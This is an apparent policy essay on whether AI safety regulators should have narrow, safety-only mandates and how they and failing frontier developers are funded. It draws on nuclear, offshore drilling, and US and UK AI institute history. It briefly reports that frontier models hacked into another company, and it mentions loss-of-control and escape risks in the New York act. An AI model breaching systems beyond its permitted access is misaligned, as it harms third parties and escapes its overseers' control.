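# Narrow mandates for AI safety regulators, and who pays when a frontier developer fails

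## What a narrow mandate is, and what a backstop pays for

Governments usually regulate dangerous industries through specialised public bodies. The law or minister that sets up such a body gives it a mandate, which is a task and the powers to carry it out. A body with a broad mandate has to help an industry grow and also keep it safe. A body with a narrow mandate, called a single-purpose regulator, has one goal, usually safety, and no duty to promote the industry. Governments have tried both designs in older industries and are now choosing between them for artificial intelligence.

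A regulator needs an income that its opponents can't easily cut off, and the companies it oversees may run out of money while they still control something dangerous. A backstop is a promise, usually from the state, to supply money when the normal source fails. It can protect the regulator, a company, or the people a company has harmed.

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and the public bodies that deal with them are small. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten and the cost of each new system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. These frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, and by late 2026 they had promised to spend very large sums on computing. The US government body that tests their models, recently renamed the Center for Advancing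 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House*. New York State's new office for the same companies announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to the local radio station WRFA, in *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

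### Four choices in a mandate

Whoever writes a regulator's mandate decides, explicitly or by omission, which companies it covers, which harms count, which powers the regulator has and which goals are excluded.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is a good example of setting a law's scope by company. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan think the computing threshold is a poor proxy for danger. In 2024 OpenAI released a small model, o1-mini, that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Part of its skill came from computing done while answering,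 which a count of training operations leaves out. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather choose which companies to cover by, for example, their total yearly spending on AI research.

New York has gone part of the way. Its count of training compute includes the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow initial training, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains, and it also considers revenue, which measures the company instead of the model. But revenue doesn't measure spending, so a laboratory funded by investors could train the most capable model in the world and owe only the lighter duties.

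The same act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The developer's model must be capable of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that hurt several hundred teenagers one at a time would fall outside this definition. New York's lawmakers dealt with chatbots and minors in a separate law, which the governor signed in October 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

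Powers vary even more. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) examines models under voluntary agreements, and nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to act on what it finds. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described this weakness in July 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, can keep a drug off the market until its staff are satisfied. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, attributes the FDA's strength to this control over market entry and finds only scattered equivalents for AI.

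The last choice, which department houses the body, is the easiest to overlook, but a body can take on its parent department's goals. CAISSI belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose mission is economic growth. Transformer reported that some members of the House science committee have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State for that reason. CAISSI's current name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, doesn't mention safety.

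### The argument for one goal

An agency has a dual mandate when it must pursue two goals that can conflict, and US law contains many such mandates. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), a law review article about federal agencies, gives the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to promote both the growth and the safety of civil aviation. The FDA must screen out bad drugs, which takes time, and approve good ones quickly.

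That can go wrong even if the staff are honest and want to do both, and the standard explanation comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who gives a worker several tasks and sees only imperfect measurements of the results. The main example is a schoolteacher. Basic skills show up in test scores, while curiosity and clear thinking mostly don't, so a teacher whose pay depends on scores will shift time from teaching those to teaching basic skills.

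In the simplest version, the teacher finds effort equally hard on either task. Let a1 be the reward for an extra unit of test preparation and a2 the reward for an extra unit of teaching children to think. The teacher will keep doing both only if a1 = a2, since otherwise every spare hour goes to the better-paid task. If nobody can measure the second task, a2 is zero, so a1 must be zero too. A flat salary then works better than a bonus, even though test scores accurately measure what they cover.

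The more general version allows the tasks to compete less completely. The best reward for the measured task is then proportional to

B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

where B1 is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B2 is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and the ratio in brackets is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work crowds out. (The formula then scales this down for the worker's aversion to risk and the noise in the measurement.) If the crowding-out is expensive enough, the best reward is below zero.

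Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, even when the two workers are identical, and to offer strong incentives only to the first. This is the theoretical basis of the case for taking safety away from a body that also promotes an industry. The model assumes, however, that people will do a certain amount of work without any reward for results, so a safety regulator on flat salaries depends on staff who care about safety anyway.

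Biber applies the argument to government, with Congress as the employer and the agency as the worker. Congress can't pay bonuses, but it can cut an agency's budget, narrow its jurisdiction or summon its head to an unpleasant hearing. He predicts that agencies will underperform on hard-to-measure goals that conflict with easily measured ones. This can happen without laziness or industry influence. Even an agency that wants exactly what Congress wants will neglect the hard-to-measure goals if Congress can't be sure they agree and judges the agency by measured results.

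A hypothetical office that licenses AI models shows the size of the effect. Its staff have a combined 100 working days a month. Each approval takes five days of paperwork and is worth $2 million, because it gets a useful product to the public sooner. The remaining days go to testing both new models and those already in use, which lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 billion.

| Days on paperwork | Days on testing | Approvals a month | Their value | Chance of disaster in the month | Expected loss | Net result |
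|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | $40m | 1% | $100m | −$60m |
| 60 | 40 | 12 | $24m | 0.2% | $20m | +$4m |
| 10 | 90 | 2 | $4m | 0.1% | $10m | −$6m |

The public does best with 40 days of testing, but the legislators who set the budget see only the approvals. A director who abandons testing can show them 240 approvals a year instead of 144, and costs the public $64 million a month in expectation. Disasters usually won't expose this director soon. With no testing, the chance of a year without a disaster is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 89 percent, compared with about 98 percent with 40 days of testing. So in most years, a director who abandons testing has the same clean record as one who tests for 40 days, with 96 more approvals.

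If the 40 testing days went to a separate body whose head answers only for safety, nobody there would gain anything by moving a tester to paperwork.

### The argument against

The bottom row of the table shows the critics' objection. Suppose the safety body controls all 100 days and answers only for disasters. Raising testing from 40 days to 90 halves the remaining risk, which is worth $10 million a month, but holds up ten approvals worth $20 million. The head of that body would be following the mandate faithfully and leaving the public worse off. Ball and Ramakrishnan have a similar worry about AI, that rules covering more and more companies take scarce experts away from the worst risks and slow the rest of the economy. Biber describes one remedy, a second body that checks the first, as when the White House budget office reviews agencies' rules for economic efficiency. But this review takes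 up much of the president's staff time, which delegation was supposed to save.

Applicants stuck in a queue know who they are and complain, which helps correct this mistake. The people a safety regulator has saved don't know that it saved them, so it has a harder time getting money from legislators than a body that promotes an industry, whose customers will lobby for its budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISSI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years running, up to fiscal 2026, while Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write it into law, thought it would need closer to $100 million. The example is imperfect, because the president's science adviser and OpenAI both called for more resources, but their support evidently wasn't enough by itself to secure the money. Some observers told the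 Associated Press that moving CAISSI's officials closer to the president might bring in more money. That may be right, but critics in the same story worried that the White House could then alter or mute the findings.

A narrow body also misses harms that are not on its list. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued to the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Defenders of a narrow mandate can reply that other agencies already handle those risks, and the AI Now Institute points to work on AI at the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission. That reply fails if the law that creates the narrow body also stops others from acting. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove state rules on harms that the new federal body has no mandate to address.

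Sometimes the goals can't be separated. Biber's example is public land, where it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same ground. Someone would have to coordinate them, and would then face every conflict the split was meant to remove. Parts of AI look similar, because holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws affects both attackers and the people trying to repair the software.

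*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) challenges, on empirical grounds, the common view that competing missions explain the regulatory failures behind the housing crash, the Gulf oil spill and Fukushima. On theory alone, the case for a single goal is strongest where promotion is easy to measure, safety is hard to measure, and different people can do the two tasks.

### Who pays the regulator

A regulator's funding usually comes from an appropriation, which is money that a legislature votes to a public body, normally each year. CAISSI depends mainly on one. The yearly vote keeps the regulator answerable to elected officials, but it also gives its opponents a chance each year to deprive it of money.

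The main alternative is an assessment, a compulsory charge on the companies under regulation. New York's large frontier developers will pay one. An assessment is not always protected funding, which is money that reaches a regulator without a yearly vote, because a legislature can make companies pay and still decide each year how much the regulator may spend. Having so few frontier developers can also make the income unstable. If five companies share the cost equally and two collapse in the same slump, the other three must each pay two-thirds more, or the regulator loses 40 percent of its income while it has two failing companies to watch.

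An industry can also use membership fees to fund a self-regulatory organization, which writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, is the best-known example. Members will expect some say in the rules because they fund the organization, but they also know the business far better than most officials do.

Fees can bring the measurement problem back in. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that drug companies' fees paid for about 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the terms with the industry for five years at a time, and reports to the companies on how it used their money and whether it met its deadlines. AI Now objects that this makes the regulator answerable to the companies it reviews. The multitask argument suggests a further objection, which would hold even if the companies never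 asked for a favour. Because deadlines are easier to count than missed side effects, a regulator's income can depend on speed even when safety is its only goal in law.

### What a backstop protects

A backstop for the regulator keeps its staff working when a legislature fails to pass a budget or the companies stop paying. It might be a reserve fund or a standing right to draw on the treasury. The sums are small by government standards, since CAISSI's whole appropriation is $10 million a year.

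A backstop for a company costs far more. The state can lend, guarantee debts or buy shares. It can also take legal control and keep the business running, which is known in American law as conservatorship. Some industries have a resolution regime, special rules for closing or restructuring a failing firm without cutting off the services that others depend on. The safety argument for paying is that somebody has to keep guarding a developer's models, and the people who know how will leave when their wages stop. The argument against is moral hazard, because owners and lenders who expect a rescue will take bigger risks.

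A backstop for victims pays people the company has harmed but can't fully compensate. Suppose the $10 billion disaster in the invented example happens, and the developer responsible has $2 billion left. Its victims will recover at most 20 cents on the dollar from the company. A compensation fund could cover the remaining $8 billion and let the company fail. Rescuing the company could save its engineers' jobs without helping the victims. Politicians who promise a "backstop" in an emergency may mean either a victims' fund or a company rescue.

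A rescue also gives the state a dual mandate, even if the statute gives the regulator only one. Once a government has lent a developer billions, it wants the developer to earn enough to repay the loan, and the officials who decide whether a profitable model is safe to release work for the same government.

Older regulators have been through failures and budget fights that the AI bodies haven't yet faced. For each, it is useful to ask who wrote its mandate, who pays for it, what crisis it faced and what survived. Who wrote the mandate matters because undoing a statute takes a vote, while officials can undo an instruction much faster. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI, whose duties had no statute behind them, from publishing its assessments of models, though testing continued. Survival is usually partial, and a body can keep its name, staff and budget after losing the most important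 part of its task.

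## Nuclear power and offshore drilling: taking safety away from the promoter

The United States has twice taken safety staff out of a body that had another interest in the industry, first in nuclear power and later in offshore drilling. It has since reversed most of the offshore separation and weakened the nuclear one.

Writers on AI policy often look to nuclear history for precedents. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and concluded that a precedent can serve as a warning even where the technologies differ. For a future AI regulator, the useful part of the nuclear and offshore drilling histories is how officials changed a safety body's task after someone else had set it.

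### One commission to build reactors and check them

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme, and in 1954 it opened nuclear technology to private companies. The AEC then had to help electricity companies build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe enough to run. Its research staff developed the technology that its licensing staff reviewed, and both groups answered to the same commissioners.

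The conflict became public in the early 1970s at hearings on emergency core cooling systems, which flood a reactor with water when it loses its normal coolant. Some of the AEC's own experts testified that they doubted the systems would work as well as the commission assumed.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Research, promotion and weapons work went to a new energy administration, which became part of the Department of Energy three years later. Licensing and inspection went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 with the AEC's old regulatory staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new agency.

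The NRC must by law ensure that the public has adequate protection from reactors and radioactive materials. When it judges whether a reactor meets that standard, it may consider only public health and safety, and it must license any applicant that meets the requirements, as Christopher Hanson, then the agency's chair, explained in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* (2025). Five commissioners run the agency. The president nominates them, and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and the president picks the chair.

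Applicants and licence holders pay for most of the NRC's work. Applicants pay for each hour that staff spend on their applications, at a rate a little above $300 in fiscal 2025. Licence holders, including hospitals that use radioactive materials, pay an annual fee. The NRC sets the annual fees so that, together with the hourly fees, they cover its budget, apart from some activities that Congress has excluded.

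For example, with a hypothetical budget of $900 million, if Congress excludes $150 million and hourly charges bring in $200 million, licence holders must pay the remaining $550 million in annual fees. If a new rule then stops the agency from collecting $50 million of those hourly charges, annual fees rise to $600 million, unless the agency does less work or Congress makes up the difference.

The NRC charges an assessment, but its funding isn't protected because Congress still votes on its budget each year. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 full-time jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* (2026).

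### From adequate protection to "enabling"

In July 2024 President Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed to speed up the licensing of new reactors. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

Hanson argued that this changed very little. Congress had dropped an early draft of the bill that would have amended the 1974 act itself. He reasoned that telling an agency not to limit something unnecessarily asks it to avoid a mistake, not to promote anything, and implies that some limits are necessary. His proposed statement therefore opened with protecting people and the environment and kept Congress's wording about unnecessary limits. It left out a phrase about benefiting society, which two colleagues had suggested, because, he wrote,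 the NRC had no power to judge what benefits society and public opinion about that changes quickly.

A week later, the commission chose the colleagues' text, which David Wright, a Republican, and Bradley Crowell, a Democrat, had written together. In the version that the NRC (2025) announced, the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The World Nuclear News report *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compared this with the old statement, in which the agency simply licensed and regulated. Protection still comes first in the new statement, but the agency is now supposed to provide it by enabling the technology's use.

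President Trump went further on May 23, 2025, in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Trump quoted the same clause of the ADVANCE Act and concluded that, as Congress had directed, the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The word "facilitating" isn't in that clause, which Hanson had read as keeping the agency out of promotion. Trump also told the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power in licensing, and set a goal of raising US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. One of his reasons was AI's need for electricity.

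The order gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an old one may keep running. A cap on the hours it can bill would enforce the deadlines. Trump also told the agency to cut staff and to rewrite its regulations wholesale by late November 2026.

### New commissioners, rules and staff cuts

In June 2025 Trump fired Hanson, who had spoken out for the agency's independence. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before Hanson, and courts were still hearing disputes over when a president may do so. By January 2026 the commission had three Republicans and two Democrats, and Trump had made Ho Nieh chairman after only five weeks as a commissioner. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the White House now reviews all the agency's draft rules.

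Some authority has also gone to the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's promotional work. The department approves test reactors itself under its Reactor Pilot Program, and it has rewritten its safety rules for them out of public view, according to OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). Seth Cohen, the department lawyer in charge of carrying out Trump's nuclear orders, told reactor companies that his job was to keep the government from being a barrier. ProPublica quotes him as saying at a meeting in Idaho, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

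An NRC rule from October 2026 makes the department's approvals more important by letting companies reuse safety analysis and test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects when they apply for a commercial licence. Trump had wanted the NRC to look only at the new risks that commercial use might bring. The final rule is more cautious, FedScoop reports. The NRC promised to review every application independently and added a subsection stating that the safety standards stay the same. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that some of the data could be classified and that the two departments accept different risks than a civilian regulator does. Even so, the department that promotes reactors can now accept much of a reactor's safety case before the application reaches the NRC. That brings back part of the AEC's arrangement without Congress amending the 1974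 act.

Two rules from November 2026 affect how others can check the NRC's work. The first puts contested licence hearings on fixed schedules, usually 18 months for the most complex applications and 12 for simpler ones. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped two of its harsher proposals, including a limit on representation by non-lawyers. The second rule narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel whose role Congress wrote into law in 1957. The committee will stop its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research, and the agency will no longer have to send it licence renewal applications. The committee will also lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The NRC estimates that this will save less than $400,000 a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member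 Minimum* (2026). The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17.

The NRC missed Trump's February 2026 deadline for proposing the whole set of new rules. It proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing around the start of July (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and a new radiation framework two weeks later.

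The NRC has proposed fixed thresholds to replace the rule that licence holders must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. It would also let companies average a worker's dose over several years. The proposal concerns an old scientific dispute about whether very small doses are harmful. US regulators have assumed that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose is (the linear no-threshold model). On a standard estimate, one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer. If a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, the model therefore predicts 50 extra deaths. If doses that small are harmless, the true number is zero. Counting deaths can't settle the question, because 50 is too few to detect among the many thousands of cancer deaths that a million people have anyway.

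The NRC is also reducing inspections. In February 2026 its staff proposed cutting direct inspection hours at a typical plant by 38 percent and security inspection hours by about half, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). By September the agency had revised both programmes.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power* (GAO, 2026) that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The agency had started 2025 with roughly 2,800 staff, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*, and those who left that year included its general counsel and many of its most senior technical experts. The ADVANCE Act gave the NRC special powers to hire faster and pay more, but by July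 2026 the agency had used them only to give 18 people performance bonuses, worth $335,000 in total.

### Was the old NRC too slow?

Trump argues for reform by pointing out that the US authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, while only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. This shows that the US largely stopped building reactors, but not that licensing was the reason. If companies got permission for other reactors and never ran them, slow licensing can't be the whole explanation. Construction costs and weak growth in electricity demand also discouraged buyers.

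The order also accuses the NRC of dragging out reviews to collect more hourly fees, but an extra hour of review gives the agency no extra money to spend, because Congress sets its budget and annual fees cover whatever the hourly charges don't. The agency also has no financial reason to hurry, which is a real problem because applicants pay for every week of delay. The fixed cap would change that, but at the expense of whoever pays the annual fees. Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the two congressional panels that write the NRC's budget, raised the point in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, asking how much the cost of rewriting the rules would add to the fees of medical and materials licensees.

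A better argument for reform is that a regulator with only one goal ignores the harm done by the alternatives. If a reactor doesn't get built, a gas or coal plant may run in its place, and its pollution has health effects that the NRC doesn't count. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society*, which supports reform, treats the benefits of nuclear energy as the whole purpose of the ADVANCE Act. But someone who accepts this argument could still want Congress or the energy department to weigh the benefits and the NRC to decide whether a particular design is safe, which was roughly the arrangement of 1974.

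Nieh told an energy conference in June 2026 that "independence does not mean isolation," and that the NRC shared the administration's wish for faster licensing and hadn't compromised its safety mission (Acharya 2026). By then the agency had approved a fuel plant for advanced reactors and given TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, a construction permit. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the agency was never wholly independent and that this need not be a problem.

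Critics at a Columbia University roundtable in February 2026 thought the industry itself could suffer. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, people may stop supporting nuclear power if they lose trust in the regulator, and American interests abroad would suffer as well.

Both sides can cite the NRC's faster approvals, because it is very hard for outsiders to tell whether the agency cut useless work or checks that would eventually have caught a problem. Murray and Kaptur therefore asked the agency for baseline safety data and asked what results would lead it to restore a dropped rule. A regulator that specified those results in advance would at least give Congress a way to find out whether dropping the rule was a mistake.

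### Oil revenue and rig inspections

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency in the management of offshore oil. The agency leased areas of seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs and collected the government's share of the revenue, sometimes by taking oil and selling it.

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) recounts that Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, said the Minerals Management Service had three conflicting missions and ordered its break-up a month after the spill began. The department first moved revenue collection to a separate office. In 2011 it divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM),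 which handled leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which inspected rigs.

Christopher Carrigan, the public policy scholar who questioned the usual account of this and two other regulatory failures, has two kinds of evidence on whether such splits help. The first is statistical and seems to support Salazar's split. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018) compared federal agencies using the scores that the White House budget office gave government programmes under President George W. Bush. Regulators that also did other kinds of work scored lower on average than agencies that specialised.

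An average like this can't show that splitting an agency would raise its score. Congress may give mixed agencies harder jobs, and those jobs would still be hard after a split. The scores also measured how well officials thought a programme was managed and met its goals, not whether it prevented a blowout.

Carrigan also studied the offshore agency in detail in *Structured to Fail?*, and he doubts that the conflict between collecting revenue and policing safety led to the spill. The two jobs were already well separated. The revenue staff worked mainly from Lakewood, Colorado, under their own associate director, while most of the offshore staff worked on the Gulf. He gives more weight to politics, because presidents and Congresses had wanted more domestic oil for years and a separate safety agency would have faced the same demand. He also argues that one agency with competing tasks can do better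 than two when the tasks depend on each other, because two agencies would have to coordinate.

His argument is convincing about revenue but less so about leasing. The people who planned and approved offshore development worked in the same part of the agency as those who inspected it, so a manager there did face both goals. The bipartisan federal commission that investigated the spill reported in 2011 that combining leasing and safety in one office had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and made the agency more open to outside pressure. On this reading, Salazar's first step separated two groups that rarely met, and most of the benefit came from the second step.

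### Merged again

On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reversed the second step by signing an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* (Interior Department, 2026), that merged BOEM and BSEE into one bureau. A single director now oversees both leasing and safety enforcement. The order kept the first step, leaving revenue collection in its own office to avoid conflicts of interest.

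Burgum's order gives two reasons. The first is that two bureaus with related work had needed separate executives, computer systems and support staff, and had spent time coordinating with each other. The second is that, according to the department, reviews of the Deepwater Horizon disaster traced its root causes mainly to the companies' operational failures and not to how the old agency was organised. That is a fair account of why the well blew out, but it doesn't settle whether a better regulator would have stopped the companies in time, and the 2011 commission did find fault with the agency's organisation. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) had gone further, arguing that regulatory failures made the disaster possible.

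The industry also complained that the split, which left two agencies working under one statute, had caused inconsistent decisions and delays, according to Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* (2026). Officials had also needed to keep adjusting the boundary between the agencies. As late as 2023, the department moved safety oversight of offshore wind from BOEM to BSEE, according to Schuler's *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (2026).

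Whether the merger will produce more inspections is unclear. Burgum told Congress in May that he wanted more inspectors and would save on communications, computing and personnel staff. The administration has also proposed cutting the combined workforce by 20 percent, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). The lead investigator of the 2011 commission called the merger "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, who regulated offshore energy for many years, thought the new bureau could still focus on safety if the department designed it properly.

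It isn't encouraging that leasing is moving ahead of safety arrangements. Burgum gave the new director up to nine months to finish organising the bureau, including deciding who has authority over safety enforcement, and a year to report on inspections. *Trump Administration Advances First Offshore Critical Minerals Lease Sale* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the bureau took less than a week to issue a proposed notice for the first sale of leases to mine critical minerals offshore.

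### What lasted

For almost fifteen years, the offshore split gave safety its own director, who was not responsible for lease sales. Nobody has shown that this prevented a spill, and large spills are so rare that fifteen years may be too short to show it. The rules written after the disaster on well control, blowout preventers and safety management remain in force under the merged bureau, though their effect depends on inspectors. The merger's supporters are probably right that two bureaus cost more to run than one, but the order contains no estimate of how much more.

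An Interior secretary created BOEM and BSEE by order, and a later secretary, Burgum, used a four-page order, effective immediately, to merge them. Senator Jeff Merkley complained that Burgum hadn't notified Congress in advance, as the law required, and four Democratic lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate, but neither move stopped the merger.

The 1974 act has protected the NRC better, because no president can repeal a statute alone. After more than fifty years, the agency still exists and must still find adequate protection before it issues a licence. Trump instead changed what the law leaves to the president or the commission, including the chairman, the deadlines, the amount of inspection and most of the rules. A later president could reverse much of that in the same way. Replacing the experience of the roughly 500 people who left would take far longer, and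 Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would be taking their places.

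## The British, American and EU AI bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have no statute of their own. Ministers created them, much as an interior secretary created the offshore safety bureau, and later ministers can change their tasks without a legislative vote. The EU's AI Office works under the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024. All three bodies started within about a year, so comparing them gives some idea of what a statute adds.

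### Britain: influence without legal powers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute tests advanced models, often before their release, and publishes research on what they can do. It needed no act of Parliament, so it could hire researchers and start testing within months.

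Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He wanted it to focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Rishi Sunak's government, which set up the institute, had listed bias among its original concerns. Parliament did not vote on the change.

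The British institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The funding seems to have produced results, because the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the institute's testers found and none that CAISI found.

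But the institute can't make a developer hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. Its influence comes from being useful to companies and close to ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI. At the end of November 2026 its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham, who had taken office in July with little apparent interest in AI, then pledged to take personal charge of Britain's defence against its risks. He also promised to press for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in November 2027, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had also alarmed him, so the letter doesn't fully explain his pledges.

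Plans for a statute have moved much more slowly. In 2024 Kyle said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers. Neither Keir Starmer, then prime minister, nor Burnham had introduced such a bill by September 2026, when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reviewed the position. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced his own bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it had no government backing, and such bills rarely become law.

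The government's nearest substitute is an existing cybersecurity bill. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to amend it to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She said even the reporting duty might fall only on operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

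A British statute also couldn't guarantee the institute access to the most capable models, which come from American companies. For part of 2026, the Trump administration stopped testers outside the United States from examining them. The institute had regained access by October, when Narayan said that it was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't make Washington allow foreign testing. A company subject to both a British testing requirement and an American ban would probably sell elsewhere.

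### CAISI: three names and three directors

President Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre's latest name, CAISSI, includes the new term.

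The first renaming left much of the work in place but changed its scope. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that Lutnick's department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that the list left out loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against its developer's wishes. This risk is hard to demonstrate until it happens. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later disclosed three similar breaches by its own models.

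CAISI, the main American office for testing frontier models, had about $15 million to spend in 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. Bills in Congress would establish the centre in law and give it more money, but none had passed.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as CAISI's director. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone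 else. The two accounts differ on whether he had started the job, but in both the administration could drop him without giving a public reason. An NRC commissioner at least has a fixed term and can challenge a dismissal in court.

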